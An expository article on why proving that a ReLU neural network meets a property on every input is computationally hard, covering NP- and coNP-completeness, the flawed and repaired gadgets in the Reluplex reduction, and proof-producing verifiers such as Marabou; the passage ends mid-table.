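# The computational hardness of proving that a neural network satisfies a property on every input

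## What does it mean to certify a network on every input?

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a neural network meets a stated requirement on every input from a given set. Running the network on one input takes a fraction of a second but checks only that input, while a proof has to cover infinitely many. For the most widely studied kind of network, this problem is computationally hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

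Much of the interest in the problem comes from safety-critical machines. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the speed and course of the aircraft and any nearby intruder, and outputs an advisory to keep course or turn. They proved several properties of these networks, for instance that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. They also argued that the general problem is hard, and later theory builds on that argument.

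### ReLU networks and their properties

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies a simple function, the activation function, to each resulting number. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for rectified linear unit) that function is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For an input x and k hidden layers, the formula is

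h₀ = x

hᵢ = max(0, Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, k

N(x) = Vhₖ + c

where max acts on each entry separately. The weights and biases are rational numbers, so the network has a finite description with a definite length. A ReLU is active when its incoming value is positive and inactive otherwise. Once it is clear which ReLUs are active, only addition and multiplication by constants remain, and the network is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). The whole network is therefore piecewise linear, and the difficulty lies in the number of pieces.

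Even a tiny network can be hard to understand. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) builds a network with three ReLUs that returns the larger of two numbers, using the identity max(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂. One ReLU computes the first term, and the other two carry x₂ through the layer as max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂). With weights such as 0.33 and 1.13 instead, the same design returns 3.049 on the pair (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). This network seems to approximate the maximum, but these three outputs don't bound its error on any other pair.

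A property, or specification, pairs an input region with a condition on the output, and a proof covers only the property as written. The region is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, or a ball, which contains every point within a fixed distance of a chosen one. The condition usually consists of linear inequalities. Robustness is a common example. It can require that, for every image in a small ball around a photograph of a dog, the score for "dog" stays above the score for every other label. Bollig points out that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, so the full correctness of an image classifier cannot be specified, while robustness is easy to state.

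Every property gives rise to two yes-or-no problems, which always have opposite answers. The violation problem is to decide whether some input in the region produces an output that breaks the condition. The safety problem is to decide whether every input in the region produces an output that meets the condition.

### A network with six ReLUs

A small example makes these definitions concrete. Take three inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the function

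g(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|.

Since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), two ReLUs compute each absolute value, and g is the sum of six ReLUs in a single hidden layer. The property is that g ≤ 2 on the whole box. Here are the six values at two points of the box:

| ReLU | at (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) | at (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 1 |
| max(0, x₂ − x₁) | 0.7 | 0 |
| max(0, x₂ − x₃) | 0.4 | 0 |
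| max(0, x₃ − x₂) | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, x₁ − x₃) | 0 | 1 |
| max(0, x₃ − x₁) | 0.3 | 0 |
| g (the sum) | 1.4 | 2 |

Neither point violates the property, but g = 2 at the second, so it matters whether the violation problem uses a strict inequality. No point in the box satisfies g > 2, which is the negation of g ≤ 2, but the second point does satisfy g ≥ 2.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) also use ReLUs of the form max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. They turn a question about graphs into a question about networks by building a layer with one such ReLU for each arrow of a directed graph. The six ReLUs above correspond to a triangle with arrows in both directions along each side.

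Suppose that a tester evaluates a network on a grid with spacing 0.01, which has 101³ = 1,030,301 points in the box, and finds no value above 2. The network could be g. It could also be g + s, where

s(x) = 300 · max(0, 0.01 − |x₁ − 0.005| − |x₂ − 0.005| − |x₃ − 0.005|).

The function s is a narrow spike. Each coordinate of a grid point lies at least 0.005 away from 0.005, so the three distances add up to at least 0.015 and s is zero on the entire grid. But at the point (0.005, 0.005, 0.005), g is 0 and s is 3. The sum g + s is again a ReLU network, with one more layer, and it violates the property while passing all million tests. The same construction works against any finite set of test inputs, because a narrower spike always fits between them. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, therefore distinguish testing and adversarial attacks, which cannot guarantee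 the absence of errors, from formal verification, which can.

Tests can still contribute to a proof if someone supplies an argument about the points in between. The function g is a sum of absolute values, so it is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. A convex function on a box reaches its largest value at a corner, so it is enough to test the box's eight corners. The value of g is 0 at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) and 2 at the other six, so the property holds. This argument requires convexity. The spike s is not convex, and trained networks usually are not either, because they mix positive and negative weights. Even for a convex function, the number of corners doubles with each additional input and passes a million at twenty inputs.

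### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how fast the running time of an algorithm that solves them must grow with the length n of the problem's description. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning at most about nᶜ steps for a fixed number c. Deciding whether a chain of friends links two members of a social network is in P, because a computer can work outward from one member, following each friendship at most twice.

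NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, a group known as a clique. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of that size. Checking a proposed list of 300 names is easy, since it has only 44,850 pairs to look up. (In the general problem, the size of the group is part of the input.)

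coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have short, quickly checkable certificates. One example is deciding whether a graph has no clique of a given size. A clique of that size proves that the answer is no, but there is no obvious short proof when the answer is yes.

A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that keeps the answer the same. For example, we may want to find 300 users of a social network, no two of whom are friends. If we swap friendship and non-friendship throughout the network, any such group becomes a clique. A fast algorithm for finding cliques would therefore also solve this problem, so the clique problem is at least as hard.

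A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", such as (a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d). The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. In this example, setting a to false and b to true makes both clauses true. NP-hard problems can also lie outside NP. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026), mentions the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is NP-hard and which researchers think is harder than anything in NP. CoNP-hard and coNP-complete are defined the same way, with coNP in place of NP, and a problem is coNP-complete exactly when the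 same problem with its yes and no answers swapped is NP-complete.

For ReLU networks with linear conditions on inputs and outputs, the violation problem is NP-complete and the safety problem is coNP-complete. The literature uses "verification" for both problems, often without distinguishing them. Katz and colleagues describe verifying simple properties as NP-complete, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) repeats the description for robustness. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) explicitly defines verification as asking whether some input satisfies an output constraint. In all three, "NP-complete" applies to the violation problem. Froese and colleagues use "verification" for the question about all inputs, and therefore call it coNP-hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) does the same, and adds that the verification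 programs Marabou and α,β-CROWN answer this universal question when they certify a network.

The output of such programs can be misleading in the same way. They usually follow a convention from logic solvers, in which "SAT" (satisfiable) means that a violating input exists and "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable) means that none does, so a network that satisfies the property gets "UNSAT".

### Sound and complete verifiers

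A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "safe" for a network that breaks the property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches the correct answer and never returns "unknown".

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A slightly more useful program might bound each ReLU in the running example separately. No difference between two inputs exceeds 1, so each of the six ReLUs is at most 1 and g is at most 6. This proves g ≤ 6 but leaves g ≤ 2 undecided. The method does not use the fact that max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁) cannot both be positive.

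A verifier can also be complete if it checks every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Within one combination the network is affine, so the search for a violation becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. But the number of combinations doubles with each ReLU. The running example has 2⁶ = 64, and an ACAS Xu network, with its 300 ReLUs, has 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues designed their verifier to avoid most of this enumeration, and it often could, but they expected poor performance in the worst case. The hardness results explain this expectation, because they imply that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network unless P = NP.

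### The status of P versus NP

The condition "unless P = NP" is still necessary because nobody has proved that P and NP differ. If they were equal, the violation problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm, and reversing its answer would solve the safety problem in polynomial time too.

Two results from late 2026 are close enough to this question to cause confusion. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT with n variables needs time exponential in n. Its algorithm takes about 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) time, up to a constant in the exponent. Computational Complexity reported that this is less than exponential, but it is still far more than polynomial, so the result does not show that NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about computations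 that only add and multiply. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow judged that the proof does not supply a technique for handling computation in general, and that P versus NP remains "far out of reach".

Experts' confidence that P ≠ NP has barely changed. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his at 97% before the October refutation, 95% after it and 96% after the November proofs. Experts disagree about when a proof might arrive. Fortnow wrote on December 3 that he does not expect to see one in his lifetime, but Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *AI's assault on the impossible* that Aaronson now feels one "is not far".

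Whether NP equals coNP is a separate open problem. For verification, it is the question of whether every safe network has a short proof of its safety. If P = NP, then NP = coNP. The converse is unknown, so short safety proofs may always exist even if no fast method can find them.

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would apply only to the worst case. Fortnow notes that solvers could still work well on the problems people care about, and that P = NP could be true through an algorithm too slow to use.

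## Why is finding a violating input NP-complete?

To prove that the violation problem is NP-complete, we must show that every violation has a short certificate, which puts the problem in NP, and that some NP-hard problem reduces to it. The original 2017 proof had a gap in each part. Later work closed both, and the repairs reveal much about where the difficulty comes from.

### Every violation has a short certificate

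The obvious certificate is the violating input itself. Katz and colleagues used it in the Reluplex paper, where the procedure is to guess an input, run the network on it, and check whether the output breaks the property. Running the network is fast, so the whole check seems to take polynomial time.

A certificate for an NP problem has to be short, at most polynomially longer than the description of the problem, but an input is a list of real numbers, and some real numbers need a great many digits, or infinitely many. Suppose that a network could square its input, and that a violation occurred only where x² = 2. Then the only violating inputs would be √2 and −√2, whose decimals never end. Squaring also makes fractions very long. Squaring 1/2 k times in a row gives a denominator with about 2ᵏ binary digits.

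ReLU networks with rational weights do not have this problem, but that has to be proved. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out that the Reluplex paper did not prove it, and that guessing a real number is not a workable procedure unless the length of the input is bounded.

Their own proof guesses something else, an activation pattern. This is a list with one bit for each ReLU, 1 for active and 0 for inactive, so it is certainly short. If z is the incoming value of a ReLU and y is its output, the bit turns the ReLU into linear conditions:

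- bit 1: z ≥ 0 and y = z
- bit 0: z ≤ 0 and y = 0

The rest of the network consists of affine maps, which are already linear equations, and the conditions on the input and output are linear too. Together they form a linear program whose size is proportional to the combined size of the network and the property, so checking a guess takes polynomial time.

Any solution of the linear program consists of an input and the values the network computes on it, so that input violates the property. Conversely, if a violating input exists, we can run the network on it and record which ReLUs are active. The linear program for that pattern then has a solution. A ReLU whose incoming value is exactly 0 can be assigned either bit, because its output is 0 in both cases.

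For example, take the function g = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃| from the previous section, and let the property be that g stays below 2. A violation is a point of the box with g ≥ 2. At the harmless point (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), the active ReLUs are max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₂ − x₃) and max(0, x₃ − x₁). For this pattern the conditions on the six ReLUs amount to x₁ ≤ x₃ ≤ x₂, and the output simplifies to

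g = (x₂ − x₁) + (x₂ − x₃) + (x₃ − x₁) = 2x₂ − 2x₁.

So g ≥ 2 forces x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0, and x₃ can be anything between 0 and 1. This pattern therefore gives a violating input. Guessing 1 for all six bits would have failed, because the conditions then force x₁ = x₂ = x₃, so g is 0 and the linear program has no solution.

The same example shows why short violating inputs exist. The solutions for the successful pattern form a line segment. Some of its points, such as (0, 1, 1/√2), can't be written exactly as finite decimals or fractions, but its endpoints, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), can. In general, the solutions of a linear program over a box, if there are any, form a solid with flat faces and at least one corner. At a corner, enough of the inequalities hold with equality to determine every variable, so the coordinates solve a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. By Cramer's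 rule, each coordinate is a quotient of two determinants. The determinant of an n × n matrix of b-bit integers has at most about n(b + log n) bits, so the coordinates have polynomial length.

In 2021, Sälzer and Lange knew of no argument for such a bound. A year later, in the journal version, they obtained it as a corollary of their own proof, using a standard theorem about the size of solutions to linear programs. Katz and colleagues had therefore proposed a valid certificate and lacked only its justification.

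The property g ≤ 2 fails only where g > 2, and a linear program cannot contain a strict inequality. Instead, we can maximise g over the solutions for the guessed pattern and check whether the maximum exceeds 2. For the pattern above, the maximum is exactly 2, so no input with that pattern violates the property.

The only guesses in this proof are about the ReLUs. Bollig observes that if a network has no ReLUs, the violation problem is a linear program. With a small fixed number of ReLUs, a computer can try every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. This case is discussed later with the other restricted networks.

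One can also leave the guessing to a general-purpose solver, by making each bit s a variable that must be 0 or 1. The conditions

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + M(1 − s), y ≤ Ms

then describe the ReLU, provided that M is larger than any value that z can take in either direction. Setting s = 1 forces y = z, and setting s = 0 forces y = 0. Katz and colleagues used an encoding of this kind to compare their verifier with the commercial solver Gurobi. Sälzer and Lange considered it as an alternative route to their theorem, but a suitable M may not exist when the input region is unbounded. Their proof with guessed patterns has no such restriction.

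Bollig proves that the problem is still in NP when a query involves several ReLU networks and joins linear conditions with "and" and "or". For example, the query might be whether a large network and its smaller replacement choose different labels for some input, or whether two loan applicants who differ only in gender can receive different decisions.

### A network whose maximum is a maximum cut

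The shortest proof of hardness starts from maximum cut, a standard NP-complete problem about graphs. A cut divides the vertices of a graph into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. The problem is to decide whether a graph has a cut of size at least k.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a network that turns this problem into a violation problem. It has one input xᵢ for each vertex i, between 0 and 1, and computes

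g_G(x) = the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges {i, j} of the graph G.

For a triangle, this construction gives the running example g. As in g, each edge uses two ReLUs in a single hidden layer. The construction is closely related to earlier ones by Froese and colleagues.

The largest value of g_G on the box equals the size of the largest cut. At a corner of the box, every input is 0 or 1, so the corner divides the vertices into those with input 0 and those with input 1. An edge contributes 1 to g_G if its ends lie in different groups and 0 if they lie in the same group, so the value of g_G at the corner is the size of the cut. The maximum over the box is therefore at least the size of the largest cut.

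No point inside the box gives a larger value than the best corner, because g_G is convex for the same reason as g. If we start at any point and hold every input fixed except x₁, g_G is a convex function of x₁, so it is largest at 0 or 1. We can therefore move x₁ to one of those values without lowering g_G. Doing the same with each remaining input in turn takes us to a corner where g_G is at least as large as it was at the start, and its value there is the size of some cut.

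Here is the procedure for the triangle, starting from the point used above:

| Step | Point | g |
|---|---|---|
| start | (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) | 1.4 |
| move x₁ to 0 | (0, 0.9, 0.5) | 1.8 |
| move x₂ to 1 | (0, 1, 0.5) | 2 |
| move x₃ to 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |

In the first step, moving x₁ to 1 instead would have lowered g to 1.0. In the last step, both ends give 2. The final corner puts vertex 2 in one group and vertices 1 and 3 in the other, which cuts two of the three edges. No cut of a triangle contains all three edges, because two of the vertices must share a group. So the maximum is 2, which matches the check of all eight corners in the previous section.

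The reduction uses the property g_G ≤ k − ½. Since the maximum of g_G is a whole number, the property fails exactly when the graph has a cut with at least k edges. For the triangle, k = 2 gives the property g ≤ 1.5, which fails at (0, 1, 0). Setting k = 3 gives g ≤ 2.5, which holds. A computer can write down the network in one pass through the list of edges, with weights of 1, 0 and −1 and no biases. The violation problem is therefore NP-hard.

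The hardness proof uses a convex function, g_G, even though convex problems have a reputation for being easy. That reputation comes from minimisation, and g_G is easy to minimise because any point whose coordinates are all equal attains its minimum of 0. A verifier, however, has to bound the maximum. Convexity narrows the search to the corners, but a large graph produces too many of them to check one by one.

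The coordinate-by-coordinate procedure proves that some corner is optimal, but it does not remove this difficulty, because it can stop at a corner that is not optimal. For example, on a square with vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order around it, the procedure might start at (1, 1, 0, 0), where g_G is 2. Each vertex has one neighbour with value 0 and one with value 1, so changing any single input leaves the output at 2. But at (1, 0, 1, 0), all four edges are cut and g_G is 4.

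### The original reduction from 3-SAT

Katz and colleagues instead started from 3-SAT and built a network that evaluates a formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of the network, which they called gadgets, compute "not", "or" and "and".

Consider the clause (a or b or not c) from the previous section. The "not" gadget replaces c by 1 − c. The sum a + b + (1 − c) then counts how many of the three parts are true. The clause only requires at least one of them to be true, so the "or" gadget reduces every positive count to 1:

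y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + 1 − c)) = 1 − max(0, c − a − b).

The clause is false only for a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, where y = 1 − 1 = 0. For the other seven assignments, c − a − b is at most 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. Katz and colleagues call this use of the ReLU the crux of the gadget. If the network instead added up the number of true parts in each clause, a clause with three true parts could make up for two clauses with none.

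The "and" gadget adds the outputs of all the clauses. For a formula with m clauses, the sum equals m exactly when every clause is true. The property is that the sum never reaches m, so a violating input is an assignment that satisfies the formula.

The argument so far assumes that the inputs are 0 or 1, but the network also accepts every number in between, and linear conditions on the input cannot exclude those numbers. If two points satisfy a list of linear inequalities, the point halfway between them does too. Any list that allows both 0 and 1 therefore also allows ½, which breaks the reduction. When every variable is ½, every negated variable is also ½, so the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5 and y is 1, even if the formula cannot be satisfied.

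For example, eight clauses can be made from a, b and c by negating some, all or none of them. Every true-or-false assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the formula containing all eight is unsatisfiable and the sum is 7 at each corner of the box. At (½, ½, ½), however, the sum is 8, so the network has a violating input that matches no truth assignment.

Katz and colleagues saw that they had to exclude such values. For each input x they added a gadget that computes

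max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small number ε, and they required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They stated that this holds only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found that this is wrong. At x = 2ε, for instance, both terms are 0, which is an allowed value. In fact, for any ε up to ½, every x between 0 and 1 meets the requirement, so the gadget excludes nothing. The input with every variable at ½ still passes for every formula, satisfiable or not.

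Their replacement, which they call bool, is

bool(x) = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

and they require it to be exactly 0. The two ReLUs add up to |x − ½|, which is ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1. The table compares the two gadgets for ε = 0.1:

| x | original gadget (allowed: 0 to 0.1) | bool(x) (allowed: only 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
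| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

With this gadget added, the network for the clause (a or b or not c) has seven ReLUs, one for the clause and two for each variable. A violation requires y = 1 and bool(a) = bool(b) = bool(c) = 0.

- At (0, 1, 1), c − a − b is 0, so y is 1, and all three bool values are 0. This is a violation, and it matches the assignment in which a is false and b and c are true.
- At (0, 0, 1), the bool values are 0 but y is 0, because the assignment makes the clause false.
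- At (½, ½, ½), y is 1 but the bool values are −½, so the point no longer counts.
- At (1, 0.3, 0), y is 1 and bool(b) is −0.3. The point fails, but we lose nothing, because (1, 0, 0) passes.

A second clause, such as (not a or c or d), adds one ReLU and the output 1 − max(0, a − c − d). The new variable d adds two more ReLUs. The two clause outputs must now add up to 2. The input (0, 1, 0, 0) meets this requirement, and the same values satisfy the formula. In general, a formula with n variables and m clauses gives a network with 2n + m ReLUs, so the translation takes polynomial time.

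Sälzer and Lange never doubted the theorem, and the flaw did not affect the Reluplex verifier, which does not rely on the hardness proof. Sälzer and Lange report that Katz and colleagues fixed the gadget slightly differently in an extended version of the paper. That fix keeps the old formula but requires its value to be at least ε/2, which leaves only inputs within ε/2 of 0 or 1. Bollig's 2026 lecture notes use the version with bool.

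According to Sälzer and Lange, a later proof by Ruan and colleagues also had a problem with using real numbers to represent truth values. It used the signum function, which keeps only the sign of a number. Signum gives the same result for −3 and −1, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, which have opposite signs. Some real-valued solutions can therefore match no truth assignment.

The maximum-cut network needs no gadget to exclude fractions, because any input can be moved to 0 or 1 without lowering the output. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 likewise never lowers the output of Soltanalian's own 3-SAT network, which he designed to withstand random noise in the weights.

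## Why is a failure easier to prove than safety?

Anyone who doubts a reported violation can check it by running the network on the violating input. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, relies on this check because the organisers generally do not know the correct answers in advance (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it. If the input does not violate the property, the report of safety stands. A verifier gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one.

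Rounding complicates even this simple check. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. The 2026 competition required the input to lie exactly inside the allowed region. If the output missed the violation condition by at most 0.0001, the verifier still received its points, but the organisers did not penalise other verifiers for reporting that the property held.

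A claim of safety has no comparable test, because running the network on more inputs never proves that it is safe on every input. There is also good reason to think that no short, general test exists.

### The safety problem is coNP-complete

If the answer to the safety problem is no, some input violates the property. Every violation has a short certificate, so the safety problem is in coNP.

Proving safety is also coNP-hard, because every problem in NP reduces to the violation problem, and the same reductions work when we swap the yes and no answers on both sides.

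For example, the maximum-cut network g_G satisfies g_G ≤ k − ½ on the whole box exactly when the graph G has no cut with k or more edges. Listing the vertices in one group is enough to prove that such a cut exists, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every division of the vertices into two groups. A graph with 100 vertices has about 6 × 10²⁹ such divisions. Some graphs allow a shortcut, but nobody knows one that works for all graphs.

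A proof system for safety is a program that reads a network, a property and a string (the proposed proof), and accepts or rejects in polynomial time. It must accept at least one string for every safe network and no string for any unsafe network.

If NP ≠ coNP, as most complexity theorists believe, every proof system leaves some safe networks without a short proof, meaning one at most polynomially longer than the description of the network and property. A proof system with short proofs for all safe networks would put the safety problem in NP. Every problem in coNP reduces to the safety problem, so all of coNP would be in NP. Swapping yes and no answers shows that all of NP would then be in coNP, so the two classes would be equal. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about the certificates that its verifier produces.

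The definition allows any style of reasoning. It covers formal proofs in a language such as Lean, including those based on an understanding of how the network works, because a computer can check them in time polynomial in their length.

This limit applies to the length of proofs as well as the time needed to find them. If NP ≠ coNP, even a prover with unlimited time would sometimes be unable to give a short proof of safety, because none would exist.

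The limit also applies only to infinite families of networks. For any single safe network, the shortest proof has a fixed length, and we could make the proof trivial by building the answer for that network into the checker. Many families also have short proofs. For example, the vertices of a bipartite graph fall into two groups, with every edge running between them, so the largest cut contains all m edges. The tightest true bound is then g_G ≤ m, which holds because each edge contributes at most 1. The running example, g = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|, also has a short proof, since g is twice the difference between the largest and smallest input and so cannot exceed 2 on the box. We cannot tell from the assumption that NP ≠ coNP whether a particular trained network resembles these easy cases or the hard ones.

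### A proof tree for the running example

Some current verifiers write their safety certificates as trees. Each branching point splits the problem into two cases, according to whether a chosen ReLU is active. At each leaf, the remaining linear constraints have no solution, and the certificate includes a list of multipliers, called a Farkas vector, that proves this. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist for any system of linear inequalities with no solution.

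For the running example, let the property be that g stays below 2.5, so that a violation means g ≥ 2.5. Write d₁₂ for |x₁ − x₂|, which is the sum of two ReLUs, and likewise d₂₃ and d₁₃. Each ReLU receives a value z between −1 and 1. Over that range its graph lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, which gives

max(0, z) ≤ (z + 1)/2.

This is a linear relaxation of the ReLU. Adding the bounds for z and −z gives d₁₂ ≤ 1, and the other two terms are also at most 1. Before any split, we know only that g ≤ 3, which does not rule out a violation.

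Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ determines whether each ReLU in d₁₂ is active. If x₁ ≥ x₂, d₁₂ is x₁ − x₂, and otherwise it is x₂ − x₁. The tree below compares x₁ with x₂ first, then x₂ with x₃, and x₁ with x₃ only where necessary.

| Splits leading to the leaf | What the constraints imply |
|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂, x₂ ≥ x₃ | g ≤ x₁ − x₃ + 1 |
| x₁ ≥ x₂, x₃ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≥ x₃ | g = 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| x₁ ≥ x₂, x₃ ≥ x₂, x₃ ≥ x₁ | g = 2x₃ − 2x₂ |
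| x₂ ≥ x₁, x₃ ≥ x₂ | g ≤ x₃ − x₁ + 1 |
| x₂ ≥ x₁, x₂ ≥ x₃, x₁ ≥ x₃ | g = 2x₂ − 2x₃ |
| x₂ ≥ x₁, x₂ ≥ x₃, x₃ ≥ x₁ | g = 2x₂ − 2x₁ |

Every input lies between 0 and 1, so each expression is at most 2. In the second row, for example, the constraints include g ≥ 2.5, g = 2x₁ − 2x₂, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0. The Farkas vector assigns the multiplier 2 to each of the last two and 1 to the others. When we add the multiplied constraints, the variables cancel and leave 2.5 ≤ 2, which is false. A checker only has to multiply and add, because the proof already supplies the splits and multipliers.

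The tree has six leaves, one for each ordering of three numbers, which is far fewer than the 64 activation patterns. A smaller tree of this kind would fail, because the bound on g stays at 3 until the splits determine the ordering. For example, after the splits x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₃ ≥ x₂, the point (1, 0, 1) has d₁₂ = d₂₃ = 1, and the relaxation still allows d₁₃ to be 1 even though its true value is 0.

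The count assumes that the relaxations keep the range from −1 to 1. A verifier can also narrow the ranges by assuming that a violation exists. After the split x₁ ≥ x₂, a violation requires x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5, since the other two terms are at most 1 each. This narrows the ranges of x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃, and the tighter relaxations then require x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.875. Narrowing the ranges again lowers the upper bound on g to about 2.22, which contradicts the assumed violation. By symmetry, the same steps close the other branch, so two leaves are enough. The certificate must then justify each narrowed range with a lemma, so a smaller tree does not always mean a shorter proof.

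### Trees that must be exponentially large

The Farkas vector at a leaf can be short for the same reason that a linear program has short solutions. A certificate becomes long when it has many leaves or lemmas.

For trees that keep the original ranges, we can prove that some certificates are exponentially long without assuming anything about NP and coNP. A graph made of t separate triangles gives a network with 3t inputs, 6t ReLUs and a maximum output of 2t. Suppose the property is that the output stays below 2t + ½. At any leaf, a triangle contributes 2 to the upper bound if the splits settle the ordering of its inputs, and 3 if they don't. A single unsettled triangle therefore raises the bound to at least 2t + 1, which is too high to rule out a violation. The tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 6ᵗ combinations of orderings. With ten triangles, the network has 60 ReLUs and the tree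 has more than 60 million leaves.

The same property has a short proof in a slightly different format. We can prove that each triangle contributes at most 2, using six leaves per triangle, and add the bounds. Ten triangles take 60 leaves. The exponential bound therefore comes from the original proof format, and the network itself is easy to verify.

Haken proved a similar unconditional bound in 1985 for resolution, a proof format that derives new clauses from pairs of old ones, and Pudlák proved one in 1997 for cutting planes, which combine linear inequalities and round the results. Their hard examples are logical formulas. To apply such a bound to a network verifier, one has to show that one can translate every step of the verifier's reasoning into the format without making the proof much longer. Ruling out short proofs in every format would amount to proving NP ≠ coNP.

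### Verifiers that write proofs

Verifiers are large programs with bugs, and most use floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. A false report of safety looks the same as a true one, so in 2022 Isac and colleagues modified the verifier Marabou to write a proof tree as it searches. Marabou solves linear programs with the simplex algorithm, which repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another. By keeping track of the multiples, it obtains the Farkas vector with little extra work.

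Marabou tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, the collision avoidance networks from the Reluplex paper, and reported safety in 113 of the 180 cases. The proof trees for those cases had over 1.46 million leaves in total. That is an average of nearly 13,000 per case, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns of each network. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than the original search.

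The checker rejected 77 leaves across 16 cases. The researchers passed these leaves to cvc5, a solver that generally uses exact arithmetic, and it confirmed each one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's safety verdicts were therefore correct, but some of its proofs were wrong. The proofs also didn't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the search begins, so users still had to trust that step.

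A proof is only as reliable as its checker, and the first checker for Marabou was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their checker, Imarabou, uses exact arithmetic. They proved that if it accepts a Farkas vector, the constraints at that leaf have no solution. They also proved several facts about the tree's structure, for example about whether the splits cover all cases, but did not certify the whole program. Imarabou is more reliable than the C++ checker but slower.

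Even a perfect checker would certify only the mathematical description of a network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that verifiers may treat a network's numbers as real numbers, while the program that runs the network uses floating-point numbers.

### Making the proofs smaller

Marabou derives many lemmas during its search, most of them unnecessary. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) start from the contradiction at each leaf, trace back the lemmas it depends on, and delete the rest. A second step uses the slack in each contradiction. At the leaves of the running example, the contradiction 2.5 ≤ 2 has a slack of 0.5, so it would still hold if some of the bounds were slightly weaker. If a lemma improves a bound by less than the slack, the proof does not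 need it.

The table gives average results on four of their six benchmarks, for a version of the method that first tries to remove lemmas with many dependencies. Size means the number of proof vectors, including leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66 s | 8 s |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
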